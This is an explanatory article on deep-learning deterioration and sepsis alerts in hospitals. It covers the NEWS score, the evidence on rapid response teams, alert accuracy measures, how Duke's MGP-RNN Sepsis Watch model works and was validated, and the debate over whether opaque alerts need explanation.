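# Deep-learning alerts in hospitals: whether they are safe to use and what oversight rapid response teams need

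## Hospital deterioration alerts and the teams that answer them

A deterioration alert is a message, page or screen flag warning hospital staff that a patient may be about to become much sicker. It comes from an early warning system, which uses a score or model to estimate the patient's risk from routine hospital data (pulse, blood pressure, blood tests) and alerts staff when the score crosses a set threshold. The simplest systems are charts on which a nurse adds up points. Some of the newest are deep-learning models, which are neural networks with many layers that learn from the records of past patients. The nurse or doctor who gets an alert from one of these models cannot retrace how it arrived at its score.

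Most of the patients these alerts cover are on ordinary wards, where staff may measure vital signs only every few hours. Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, examined 111,346 stays on the general wards of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. In 4.6% of them, the patient had a cardiac arrest, an unplanned move to intensive care or an emergency visit from the hospital's response team, typically on the fifth day. Nearly all the patients in a system that monitors everyone will therefore have none of these events, which causes many of the problems with alerts.

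### From the first abnormal reading to the bedside

A hypothetical patient had bowel surgery two days ago. At 2 pm a nurse records 22 breaths a minute, a pulse of 96 and an oxygen saturation of 95%. Blood pressure and temperature are normal, the patient is alert, and no single reading is alarming. In most British hospitals the nurse would convert the readings into the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which the Royal College of Physicians (2017) introduced in 2012 and revised as NEWS2 five years later.

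NEWS covers six signs. Each earns between 0 and 3 points depending on how far it lies from normal, a patient on extra oxygen gets 2 more, and the nurse adds everything up. The table sets out the bands from the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), with the same patient's readings at 7 pm in the last column. (A separate oxygen scale exists for patients with a particular kind of chronic respiratory failure.)

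| Sign | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | Patient at 7 pm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | ≤8 or ≥25 | 24: 2 points |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | ≥96 | 94–95 | 92–93 | ≤91 | 93: 2 points |
| Extra oxygen | no | | yes | | yes: 2 points |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | ≤90 or ≥220 | 96: 2 points |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50 or 91–110 | 111–130 | ≤40 or ≥131 | 118: 2 points |
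| Consciousness | alert | | | newly confused or not fully alert | alert: 0 points |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0 or 38.1–39.0 | ≥39.1 | ≤35.0 | 38.6: 1 point |

At 2 pm the total was 4. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), a total of 1 to 4 requires a registered nurse to assess the patient and staff to repeat the measurements within four to six hours. Suppose the total rises to 6 at 6 pm. At 5 or more, the nurse must immediately inform the patient's doctors and request an urgent assessment by someone competent in acute illness, and staff must repeat the measurements hourly. By 7 pm the total is 11. A total of 7 or more requires an emergency assessment by a team with critical-care skills, including someone who can manage an airway. The nurse must also involve the doctors if any single sign scores 3, whatever the total.

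These thresholds are a compromise, because the Royal College of Physicians reasoned that an oversensitive score would overwhelm hospitals and fall into disrepute, while an insensitive one would miss chances to treat patients early. Its working group chose the cut-offs using the number of alerts each total would produce, how well it predicted death, and a good deal of clinical judgement. Patients with higher totals are at greater risk of death. Among 2,003 emergency patients with sepsis, 5.5% of those who first scored 0 to 4 died within 30 days, compared with 11.3% of those who scored 5 or 6 and 27.6% of those who scored 9 or more.

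Other hospitals use a list of single triggers instead of a total score. *Assessing the Impact of a Rapid Response Team on Code Blue Incidents* (Tom, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) prints the list from an 890-bed hospital in Kerala, India. Staff there call for help when, for example, the heart rate passes 130, the breathing rate passes 30, systolic pressure drops below 90 or saturation drops below 90% on oxygen. The list also includes chest pain, seizures, bleeding, confusion and low urine output. The invented patient, with 11 NEWS points, breaches none of the limits for vital signs, and only the last item on the list, concern from a nurse or the family, would prompt a call.

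Detection, or the afferent limb, covers everything up to the call for help, and the response, or efferent limb, covers what follows. A rapid response team is a group of critical-care nurses, doctors or therapists who go to a hospital patient outside intensive care whose condition is worsening. Australian hospitals call it a "medical emergency team". According to *Implementation of a Rapid Response System in a University Hospital* (Toma, Bedreag and colleagues, 2026), most teams are led by nurses or respiratory therapists in the United States, by nurses in the United Kingdom, and by doctors in Australia, New Zealand and Scandinavia. Some hospitals require staff to call when a patient meets the criteria, and others let staff decide. In Kerala any member of staff may call, and an emergency doctor, an on-call specialist, a resident, a critical-care nurse and a nursing supervisor should arrive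 within five minutes. They check the patient's airway, breathing, circulation and consciousness, start treatment, and decide whether the patient can stay where they are.

The patients that rapid response teams see vary a lot. *Beyond National Averages* (Bajouka, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares 912 calls at one community teaching hospital in the American Midwest with 347,401 calls in a national registry. In the registry, 55% of patients stayed on their ward, 30% went to intensive care and 14.3% died before discharge; at the single hospital, 5.8% died. Staff worry was among the reasons for a quarter of the registry calls, so even where hospitals use scores, a good part of detection still depends on bedside staff sensing that something is wrong.

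### Do the teams themselves save lives?

An early alert can help only if someone responds effectively, so the effectiveness of the response team limits what any model can achieve. The largest early test of these teams was MERIT, a 2005 trial in 23 Australian hospitals. Twelve randomly chosen hospitals introduced a medical emergency team and spent four months training staff in when to call it, while the other eleven kept their cardiac arrest teams. *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult than anticipated* (Chrysochoou and Gunn, 2006) reports 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions in the hospitals with the new teams and 3.1 in the others. Patient outcomes barely differed, with a combined rate of cardiac arrests, unplanned intensive care admissions and unexpected deaths of 5.31 per 1,000 admissions with the new teams and 5.86 without (p = 0.64).

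Chrysochoou and Gunn think the trial was probably too small. Its designers had calculated that 18 hospitals would be enough to detect a 30% reduction in bad outcomes, but these outcomes were rarer, and hospitals varied more, than they had assumed. Based on the trial's data, it would have needed more than 100 hospitals. Staff also missed many deteriorating patients, calling the team for only 30% of those who met the calling criteria and later went to intensive care.

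MERIT's average result was flat, but some of its investigators later analysed the hospitals by their starting rates. *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* (Chen, Flabouris and colleagues, 2009) found that the hospitals with the most bad outcomes beforehand improved the most once they had a team. One went from 15.4 events per 1,000 admissions to 5.9. Chance could explain this pattern, because hospitals that start with an unusually bad two months tend to look better later whatever anyone does. Two of the hospitals with the lowest starting rates got worse, which fits that explanation. The control hospital with the highest starting rate did not improve, which is slight evidence against chance, though only from one hospital.

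Later reviews have not settled whether early warning systems and rapid response teams reduce deaths or cardiac arrests. Cochrane's *Checklists and specialist teams to recognise and manage sick people in hospital* (2021) drew on four randomised trials with 455,226 participants and concluded, with low certainty, that early warning and response systems may make little or no difference to deaths. *Medical Emergency Systems/ Rapid Response Teams for adult in-hospital patients* (Allan, Yeung and colleagues, 2024), a draft review for the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation, counted three randomised trials and 56 observational studies. None of the trials showed a significant fall in cardiac arrests, but 39 of the observational studies did. The committee still makes a weak recommendation that hospitals consider rapid response teams.

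The two kinds of study probably differ in their results because most of the observational ones compare a hospital before and after it set up a team, and hospital death rates also change for other reasons. In MERIT, arrests and unexpected deaths fell over the study period across the two groups of hospitals combined. In *Association of Rapid Response Teams With Hospital Mortality in Medicare Patients*, Girotra, Jones and colleagues (2022) adjusted for the existing mortality trend at each of 56 American hospitals and found no overall reduction in mortality. Mortality was lower than expected at four hospitals and higher than expected at two.

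Deaths fell in the newest before-and-after studies, but the teams may not be the reason. In Kerala, deaths fell from 3.7% to 2.9% of admissions after the team began work, but the difference was no longer significant once Tom and colleagues adjusted for the monthly trend. Toma and colleagues report a bigger drop, from 8.0% to 5.3%, among 17,156 surgical patients at a Romanian hospital. There, an intensive care doctor and two residents visited ward patients who had recently left intensive care, rather than waiting for calls. That approach may be better, but the study had no comparison hospital and no data on how urgent the operations were or what other illnesses the patients had.

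A better alert could save lives if the teams work but staff call them too seldom or too late, as MERIT's 30% suggests. But if the teams add little to what ward doctors already do, even a perfect alert would change little. The trials cannot show which is the case, because they tested detection and response together. The Royal College of Physicians faced a similar problem, since nobody can tell whether a poor result comes from the score or from how staff acted on it unless hospitals standardise the response.

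### Why sepsis has no agreed answer key

Many early warning models are designed to detect one cause of deterioration, sepsis, which doctors want to treat within hours. The 2016 international definition of sepsis is "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection", meaning that the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. The Royal College of Physicians cites estimates of about 200,000 cases a year in the United Kingdom and almost 60,000 deaths.

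No test settles whether a patient has sepsis, so a doctor has to judge whether there is an infection, whether organs are failing, and whether the infection is the reason. In *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016) asked 94 physicians, nearly all critical-care specialists, to classify the same five written cases. Although the physicians could see the whole course of each case, agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.29 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Without one deliberately obvious case that almost everyone got right, kappa fell to 0.11. For a patient with suspected pneumonia, heart failure and shock, 34% chose septic shock, the most severe category, and 30% chose "none of the above".

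The formal criteria for sepsis have also changed. Older systems relied on the SIRS criteria, signs of general inflammation that 47% of ward patients show at some point in their stay. Requiring two or more of these signs still missed 12% of otherwise similar patients with severe sepsis. The 2016 revision emphasized organ failure instead.

Computers can use any of several rules to identify sepsis in hospital records. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three of them to the same 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. Sepsis-3, the usual choice in research, identified 5,832 cases. SEP-1, the rule behind American hospital quality reporting, identified 2,366, and the public health surveillance rule identified 3,881. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*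 (2024) reports that even small differences in how researchers code Sepsis-3 change how well a model appears to perform.

A sepsis model learns from past patients labelled septic or not, so it learns the rule behind the labels. In Dutta and colleagues' coding of Sepsis-3, sepsis begins when a doctor orders a culture or antibiotics. The label therefore depends partly on when a doctor became suspicious, and a model can score well by predicting that suspicion. Broader deterioration models have a similar problem. Arvelo and colleagues, for instance, counted a call to the response team as a deterioration in itself.

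### Four measures of an alert

Once a hospital has defined deterioration, it can judge a model by four measures. An invented ward of 100 patients, ten of whom deteriorate, illustrates them.

| Risk the model predicts | Patients | Deteriorations if the prediction were right | Actual deteriorations | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 6 | 60% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 3 | 15% |
| 20% | 70 | 14 | 1 | 1.4% |
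| All patients | 100 | 32 | 10 | 10% |

*Sensitivity* is the share of deteriorating patients for whom the system sends an alert in time. *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of alerts that are for patients who do deteriorate. With the threshold at 50%, the model sends 30 alerts and correctly identifies 9 of the 10 patients who deteriorate, so sensitivity is 90% and PPV is 30%. Raising the threshold to 80% reduces the alerts to 10, of which 6 are correct, so PPV doubles to 60% and sensitivity falls to 60%.

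*AUROC*, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On this ward, 10 patients deteriorated and 90 did not, which makes 900 possible pairs. The patient who deteriorated has the higher score in 795 of them, counting each tie as half, so the AUROC is 795/900, or 0.88.

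*Calibration* is agreement between predicted and observed risk. Of patients scored 20%, about 20% should have the event, but in this example 1.4% did. The model predicts 32 deteriorations and 10 occur, so it is badly calibrated even though it ranks patients well. Relabelling the three groups as 60%, 15% and 1% would make the calibration almost exact, and the AUROC would stay at 0.88 because the ranking would not change. A hospital that used the original percentages and set its alert threshold at 20% would get an alert for every patient on the ward.

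In real data too, a model with a good AUROC can give staff mostly false alerts. Dutta and colleagues studied a sepsis model from the records company Epic that produces a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, though a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. For the same patients, its AUROC was 0.89 against Sepsis-3, 0.94 against SEP-1 and 0.85 against the surveillance rule. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alerts under Sepsis-3, a score of 9, it caught 82% of cases with a PPV of 11%, so staff would have had to assess about nine patients to find one with sepsis. Under SEP-1 the PPV was lower, at 7%, despite the higher AUROC, because fewer of the same patients count as cases under that rule.

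### The two questions and three views

Alert fatigue means staff ignore or dismiss alerts because too many are false or unhelpful. This is dangerous because they may also dismiss correct alerts.

A model is opaque if its users cannot follow or check how it turns inputs into a score. NEWS is inspectable, since anyone with the chart can see that low blood pressure accounts for 2 of the invented patient's 11 points.

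A hospital thinking of replacing such a chart with a deep-learning model has to decide whether the alert is safe to use when the people who receive it cannot check its reasoning. If it uses the alert, it also has to decide what monitoring, thresholds and human review the rapid response team needs.

There are roughly three views on when deep-learning alerts are safe to use. Some people think validated alerts need no explanation, and cite Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system at Duke University Hospital. Others think staff should be able to inspect the model, and ask how much accuracy a hospital gains over a score like NEWS by using a model they can't inspect. A third group thinks each hospital must first test the alert on its own patients, whether or not anyone can inspect the model.

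## How a Gaussian-process recurrent network produces a sepsis score

Before Sepsis Watch, Duke University Hospital used NEWS to alert nurses, and the nurses cancelled 63.4% of the alerts. In *Learning to Detect Sepsis with a Multitask Gaussian Process RNN Classifier*, Futoma, Hariharan and Heller (2017) thought the score was too simple. NEWS gives a pulse of 118 two points whether it has risen from 80 or fallen from 140, and it scores each vital sign separately. They also wanted a model specific to sepsis, because injuries, pancreatitis and alcohol withdrawal can also raise NEWS.

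Their alternative, the MGP-RNN, has two parts. A multi-output Gaussian process (MGP) estimates the value of each vital sign and blood test at every hour of the stay. A recurrent neural network (RNN) then works through those estimates one hour at a time and turns them into a probability of sepsis. Later that year, Futoma, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) extended the model in *An Improved Multi-Output Gaussian Process RNN with Real-Time Validation*, this time with several Duke doctors on the team.

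### Estimating the readings nobody took

An RNN normally needs a complete set of inputs at even intervals, but hospital records have many gaps. The first model used 34 variables (5 vital signs and 29 blood tests). Over 99% of patients had each vital sign measured at least once, but some tests, such as ammonia, appeared in only 2–4% of stays. The simple fix of carrying the last value forward gives a twelve-hour-old result as much weight as a new one.

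A Gaussian process treats each variable as a curve that continues between readings. For any moment, it gives a best estimate and a standard deviation, which indicates how far off the estimate is likely to be. Just after a reading, the estimate is close to the measured value. As hours pass without a new reading, the estimate drifts back towards the variable's average and the standard deviation grows. A multi-output Gaussian process models all the variables together, so a reading of one can change the estimates of the others.

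The researchers first rescaled every variable so that 0 is its average and +1 is one standard deviation above. They then assumed that the covariance of variable m at time t and variable n at time s (how far the two move together) is:

K(m, n) × e^(−|t − s| / l)

K is a table with an entry for every pair of variables. The other factor is the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck kernel, which makes the correlation between two values fade exponentially as the time between them grows. The length scale, l, is the number of hours the correlation takes to fall to 37% of its starting value. Statisticians call this a separable kernel because one factor depends only on the variables and the other only on the times. Separability makes the calculation easier, but it means the model treats readings of every variable as going out of date at the same rate, although a pulse can change in minutes and a kidney test result usually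 takes a day or more to change.

The model also assumes some random noise in each reading. Given the readings, it calculates a posterior distribution, which describes the curves that remain plausible. Let y be the list of readings, Σ the covariances among them (including noise), C the covariances between the hourly values and the readings, and P the covariances among the hourly values. Then:

posterior mean = C Σ⁻¹ y

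posterior covariance = P − C Σ⁻¹ Cᵀ

For example, suppose a patient has a single standardised reading of +2 for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. With no noise and a length scale of 6 hours, the formulas reduce to a mean of 2e^(−d/6) and a standard deviation of √(1 − e^(−2d/6)), where d is the number of hours since the test. After 3 hours the estimate is 1.21, with a standard deviation of 0.80. After 12 hours it is 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.99, which is close to the mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 that the model would assume for a patient with no readings.

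Suppose the correlation between lactate and blood pressure in K is −0.5 (an invented figure), and at hour 12 a nurse records a blood pressure two standard deviations below average. The lactate estimate rises from 0.27 to 1.19, with a standard deviation of 0.86, without a new blood test. It is now almost as high as it was three hours after the test.

### From hourly estimates to one number

The network receives a new set of inputs for every hour since admission. In the first model these were the 34 estimates, 35 facts known on arrival (such as age and existing illnesses) and counts of the drugs given in the past hour, in eight classes. The network is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a kind of RNN with memory cells that it updates at each step:

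new memory = keep × old memory + write × new content

"Keep" and "write" are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates every hour from the latest inputs and its previous state. A fever on the first day may therefore still affect the score on the third, depending on what happened in between. Duke's LSTM has two layers of 64 units.

Because the true hourly values are uncertain, the model draws many plausible sets of curves from the posterior, runs each set through the network and averages the outputs, rather than using only the best estimates. The table shows the effect for the lactate example, without the blood pressure reading. It replaces the network with a simple formula, risk = 1/(1 + e^(3 − 2 × lactate)), with everything else held fixed, and replaces the random draws with five evenly spaced percentiles.

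| Percentile of the posterior | Lactate 3 hours after the test | Risk | Lactate 12 hours after the test | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.19 | 7% | −1.00 | 1% |
| 30th | 0.80 | 20% | −0.25 | 3% |
| 50th (best estimate) | 1.21 | 36% | 0.27 | 8% |
| 70th | 1.63 | 56% | 0.79 | 19% |
| 90th | 2.23 | 81% | 1.54 | 52% |
| Average risk | | 40% | | 17% |

Twelve hours after the test, the best estimate of lactate alone would give a risk of 8%. Averaging over the draws gives 17%, because the small chance of a high lactate adds a lot of risk. Futoma and colleagues compared the full model with a version that used only the best estimates. The full model did modestly better overall, and its advantage in avoiding false alerts was largest about three to seven hours before sepsis.

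Staff who see only the average can't tell how much the draws behind it vary. A score of 40% could come from draws that are all about 40%, in which case a new lactate test would change little. It could also come from draws ranging from 7% to 81%, as in the table, and then repeating the test is probably the most useful thing anyone could do. The spread of the draws is available when the model calculates the score, but is lost when they are averaged.

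To train the model, the researchers gave it past admissions labelled septic or not and minimised the expected loss, meaning the average penalty for wrong predictions over the posterior. In symbols, they chose the network's weights w and the Gaussian process's parameters θ (the table K, the length scale and the noise levels) to minimise:

Σᵢ E[ loss( f(Dᵢ; w), oᵢ ) ]

Dᵢ is the set of hourly inputs for admission i, f is the network's output, oᵢ is the label, and E is the average over the posterior, which depends on θ. No exact formula exists for that average, so the researchers approximated it with ten random draws per admission. They wrote each draw as the posterior mean plus scaled random noise, which let them calculate how a small change in any parameter of the network or the Gaussian process would change the loss.

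Training the Gaussian process and the recurrent network together sets K and the length scale to whatever values best predict sepsis. The loss does not measure how accurately the model estimates a patient's lactate. The estimate is an intermediate quantity used to predict sepsis, so it may not be the best available guess at what a blood test would show.

The model requires heavy computation because it has to estimate over 4,000 hourly values for an average stay of about 122 hours. Even with an approximation to speed up the draws, one pass through the training data took about ten hours. Scoring a patient took 0.3 seconds, which is fast enough for hourly updates.

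### Four changes in the improved model

In the first model, an unmeasured variable drifts back to its average regardless of treatment. In the improved version, each dose of a drug shifts the expected value of each variable, and the shift changes over time as a sum of three exponential curves. A drug that raises blood pressure can therefore raise the expected pressure for a few hours. However, the curves are fitted to ordinary records, and patients who get such drugs usually already have low pressure, so a curve may mix the drug's effect with the reason for giving it.

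Futoma and colleagues also replaced the single separable kernel with a sum of three, each with its own table K and length scale. This lets measurements of fast-changing variables go out of date sooner than measurements of slow-changing ones.

Another change, target replication, accounts for uncertainty about when sepsis begins. The original loss used only the network's output at the last hour, as if the recorded onset were exact. The new loss includes the output at every hour from two hours before the recorded onset to six hours after it.

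Finally, the researchers added missingness indicators to the network's inputs. These flags mark which blood tests staff have taken since the previous hour, separately from the results. All the additions improved performance modestly.

### What the nurse cannot question

With NEWS, a nurse who knows that a patient's pulse was 118 because he had just walked back from the bathroom can subtract the 2 points and reconsider the total. Nobody can do this with the MGP-RNN, because the reading has already changed the estimates of other variables and the network's memory, which affects every later score. The memory consists of numbers with no clinical names, and a standard network of this size has about 70,000 weights, so displaying them all would not help anyone at the bedside.

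The estimated values are hard to challenge too. In the invented example, the chart shows one lactate result from twelve hours ago, but the network uses a current estimate of 1.19, derived mostly from a blood pressure reading. A doctor might well disagree with that estimate but cannot see it. Even if the screen displayed it, it might not be a lactate level in the ordinary sense, because the Gaussian process and the network were trained together.

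The model also can't be published as a table of points, because the effect of one input depends on the others and on their order. A blood pressure of 96 could raise the score sharply in a patient whose pressure was 140 that morning and hardly at all in one who has been at 96 all week. This flexibility is the main reason for using a recurrent network, but it also makes the model opaque.

The developers, Futoma and colleagues, left for future work a way to show which inputs, at which times, contributed most to a score, though they were already trying one explanation method. In *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* (2020), Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues published a chart of the most important variables but acknowledged that frontline clinicians would have no insight into what was driving a patient's risk.

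### Learning from the doctor's suspicion

Doctors order many blood tests only when they think something is wrong, so knowing that a patient has had a test is informative whatever the result. Statisticians call this informative missingness. The indicators give the model this information directly, as do the drug counts, which cover eight classes of drugs, including antibiotics. Futoma and colleagues valued the drug counts partly because they offer some insight into the doctor's impression of the patient.

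The risk is that the score reflects what doctors already suspect. Suppose a doctor becomes worried at 3 pm and orders a lactate. The flag for lactate switches on at the next hourly update and the score rises, even if the result is normal. At 6 pm the doctor orders a blood culture, which is part of the definition of sepsis in Duke's data, and the patient now counts as a case. A retrospective study would record a correct alert two hours early, although the doctor was worried before the alert.

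It is hard to tell how often this happens, because the studies measure how early the model detected sepsis relative to when the patient met the definition. Bedoya and colleagues found a median of five hours, but this does not show how far ahead of the doctors the model was. Futoma and colleagues describe a 37-year-old woman who deteriorated after surgery for a clot in her lungs. The model would have detected sepsis 36 hours before she met the definition but 17 hours before her first antibiotics. Its estimated probability of sepsis was close to 100% once a high lactate result came back. Clinicians may have ordered that test either routinely after such surgery or because they were worried about her. The researchers presumably chose this case because the model performed especially well on it.

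There are still reasons to include these inputs. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) point out in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that the inputs improved performance in the earlier work. An alert that repeats one doctor's suspicion can also be useful if treatment has stalled. At Duke, patients with sepsis often got some of the recommended steps but missed the follow-up ones three and six hours later. But a hospital that mainly wants to find patients nobody is worried about should ask how the model performs before anyone has ordered a test, which the headline figures do not show.

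Informative missingness also affects the Gaussian process's estimates. The researchers centred each variable on its recorded values, so a standardised lactate of 0 is the average among patients who had the test, who are probably sicker than the rest. For a healthy-looking patient with no lactate result, the starting estimate is therefore likely to be too high. The network can learn to correct for this using the indicators, so losing that correction would be another drawback of removing them.

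### Two kinds of uncertainty

The spread across draws reflects uncertainty about the patient's measurements, but not about whether the network has learned the right relationship between measurements and sepsis. If staff had just measured everything, the draws would nearly coincide and the network would give almost the same output for each. This would happen even for a patient with a rare condition that hardly appeared in the training data, for whom the output might be little better than a guess.

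Training produces a single set of weights, and the model's score does not account for uncertainty in them. Futoma and colleagues recognised this limitation and suggested that other kinds of network might handle it better. Developers can roughly estimate this uncertainty by training several networks on different samples of the data and checking how much their scores for the same patient differ.

The standard deviations of the measurements also depend on fitted parameters. In the example, the twelve-hour-old lactate gives an estimate of 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.99 if the length scale is 6 hours, but 1.21 with a standard deviation of 0.80 if it is 24 hours. The first model used one length scale for every patient. So even if the screen showed a range around the score, a narrow range would not mean the score was right.

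### How many of the alerts were false

Futoma and colleagues trained and tested the improved model on 51,697 admissions to Duke over 18 months, setting aside 10% for the final test. Sepsis occurred in 21.4% of the admissions, under a definition that required at least two SIRS criteria, a blood culture and a laboratory sign of organ failure.

To test such a model, researchers must decide when to score the patients who never develop sepsis. The first study compared patients shortly before sepsis with other patients shortly before discharge, when most are well enough to go home. The second study dropped this comparison as too easy. It matched each sepsis case with four patients who had similar characteristics and lengths of stay, and scored them at the same fraction of their stay. For example, if sepsis began a quarter of the way through a patient's stay, the matched patients were scored a quarter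 of the way through theirs.

On this test, with the threshold set to catch 80% of cases four hours before sepsis, the improved model gave 1.4 false alerts for every true one, compared with 2.2 for the base model and 3.2 for NEWS. Those ratios correspond to PPVs of about 42%, 31% and 24%.

The choice of comparison patients affected the number of false alerts at least as much as the improvements to the model did. In the first study, the base model had about 0.5 false alerts per true alert, at a higher sensitivity of 85%. The data changed slightly between the studies, but the harder comparison probably explains most of the rise from 0.5 to 2.2.

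Even the matched test is easier than real use, because it aligns patients by when sepsis began, which nobody knows in advance. The researchers therefore ran a second check that imitated live use. The model scored each patient every hour, and an alert counted as true only if sepsis followed within 48 hours. The improved model again had far fewer false alerts than NEWS at every level of sensitivity, but the 1.4 figure does not come from this check.

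Bedoya and colleagues then tested the model on later patients, which is called temporal validation. They trained it on 2014–2015 admissions and applied it to 39,786 emergency department visits from March to August 2018, including people who went home without being admitted. The model predicted whether sepsis would develop within the next four hours, and the main results use the highest score in each 12-hour block. Sepsis cases averaged 14.4 a day. The table shows how many cases each method detected early when the researchers limited the number of alerts. It uses SIRS as a score, and qSOFA is a short bedside score introduced with the 2016 definition of sepsis.

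| Method | AUROC | Cases caught per day at 1 alert an hour | Cases caught per day at 3 alerts an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGP-RNN | 0.943 | 6.4 | 10.8 |
| Cox regression | 0.925 | 6.2 | 10.1 |
| Random forest | 0.905 | 6.2 | 9.9 |
| Logistic regression | 0.897 | 6.3 | 9.1 |
| SIRS | 0.748 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| NEWS | 0.690 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| qSOFA | 0.578 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The MGP-RNN easily beat NEWS, but NEWS wasn't designed to predict sepsis. The other trained models are a fairer comparison, since they learned from the same hospital's records and used the same definition of sepsis. The MGP-RNN's advantage over them depends on how many alerts the hospital can handle. At one alert an hour, it caught almost the same number of cases as logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as NEWS adds up points, and chance could easily explain the difference. At three alerts an hour, it caught 1.7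 more cases a day than logistic regression and 0.7 more than Cox regression, another method based on weighted sums.

At three alerts an hour, or 72 a day, 10.8 alerts a day were correct, which gives a PPV of 15%. Sensitivity was 75%. A lower threshold caught 87% of cases, but PPV fell to 8.2%, or about eleven false alerts for every true one, much worse than the 1.4 in the matched test. Part of the reason is that only 6.4% of the 2018 visits involved sepsis, compared with about a fifth of the matched patients. The two studies also counted alerts differently.

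AUROC instead rose, from 0.882 on held-back patients from the original period to 0.943 in 2018. Bedoya and colleagues suspect this is because the later group included many low-risk patients who were easy to rank. Even so, the model still ranked patients well about three years after its training data ended, at least at the same hospital. Independent tests matter because 11 of the 13 researchers were named inventors of the model, which Duke had licensed to a company.

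*A methodological systematic review of validation and performance* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) links the limited clinical use of real-time sepsis models to inconsistent validation methods and possible bias.

### What went into live use

Sepsis Watch went live at Duke in November 2018 without the Gaussian process. Sendak and colleagues report that the first version used only the RNN to save engineering effort, "with minimal reduction in performance". *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, by Valan, Prakash and colleagues, also describes the model tested at an Ohio health system as a recurrent network.

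If Duke could remove the Gaussian process with little loss of performance, most of the model's lead over simpler models probably came from the network itself. Bedoya and colleagues thought the lead probably came from joining the Gaussian process to the network. In the first 2017 study, however, adding the Gaussian process improved AUROC by only 4.3% over an RNN that carried old values forward.

Without the Gaussian process, the live version had no draws and so lost the model's only measure of uncertainty about missing readings. The network still needs some way to fill the gaps. If it carried the last value forward, for example, a nurse could find that value in the chart, but the network's memory and the interactions over time would be as hard to check as before. The rapid response nurse at Duke saw a simpler display, with a red card for a patient at high risk and a black card for a patient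 who already met the sepsis criteria.

Other researchers kept the Gaussian process but replaced the recurrent network with a temporal convolutional network, which slides filters along the sequence of readings. *Early Recognition of Sepsis with Gaussian Process Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2019) took this approach, as did *MGP-AttTCN* (2019), whose developers call it interpretable. Both seem to have remained research models. Recurrent networks are also still in development, and *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock* tests one on patients in the United States and Europe.

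DeepCARS, a different deep-learning system used on hospital wards in South Korea, estimates the risk of cardiac arrest from vital signs. *Prospective, multicenter validation of the deep learning-based cardiac arrest risk management system* followed 55,083 ward patients at four hospitals. DeepCARS had an AUROC of 0.869 for predicting cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care within 24 hours, compared with 0.767 for NEWS. At a hospital in Daegu, a nurse-led rapid response team answers DeepCARS alerts and direct calls from staff 24 hours a day, according to *Early Physiological Changes Before Rapid Response Team Activation*.

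## The view that validated alerts need no explanation

Duke's team made no deliberate effort to explain the scores that Sepsis Watch produces. Sendak, Elish and colleagues defend that decision in *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2020). They think a hospital can earn its staff's trust by testing a model on its own patients, holding the people who run the model to account and leaving the diagnosis to doctors. Their view contradicted the American government's strategic plan for AI research at the time, which stated that "truly trustworthy AI requires explainable AI".

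### What doctors already take on trust

Sendak, Elish and colleagues argue that staff could use a sepsis score in the same way that doctors use a blood test. A doctor who orders a blood test usually knows how often the result is misleading, but not how the analyser works. Specialists run the laboratory, and regulators hold it to a standard.

They also doubt that enough is known about sepsis to support a useful explanation. Experts often disagree about which patients have it, and nobody fully understands how it develops. One member of the Duke team said that in many ways "the human body is a black box". Treatment guidelines also prescribe much the same first steps whatever caused the sepsis, so a doctor who learned that lactate rather than pulse had raised a score would often give the same treatment. According to Sendak and colleagues, clinical leaders at Duke cared most about PPV and were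 willing to give up interpretability to improve it.

Explanations also have drawbacks. Doctors and nurses may not have the training to question a statistical model, and reading explanations may draw their attention away from the patient. Researchers disagree about what counts as an explanation. Sendak, Elish and colleagues point to Intermountain Health Care, an American hospital network that cut pressure sores by 80% after reducing 30 pages of guidelines to two steps. The example shows that staff can act well without reading the reasons. But anyone who doubted a step could still look it up in the 30 pages, which nobody can do with an alert from a recurrent network.

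### Accuracy before explanation

Philosophers have defended the same position on more general grounds. An engineer can explain every choice in the design of a bridge because the relevant physics is nearly complete. Doctors have no comparably complete theory for much of what they do. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. They trust these drugs because of their observed effects on patients.

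Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, reasoning that removing more tissue would leave less cancer to return, until trials proved them wrong. A plausible theory led doctors to give women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant, which harmed patients for no benefit. On this view, when the theory is weak, evidence that a tool works matters more than an explanation of how it works. A hospital that insists on a simpler but less accurate model will miss some patients whom the more accurate model would have caught.

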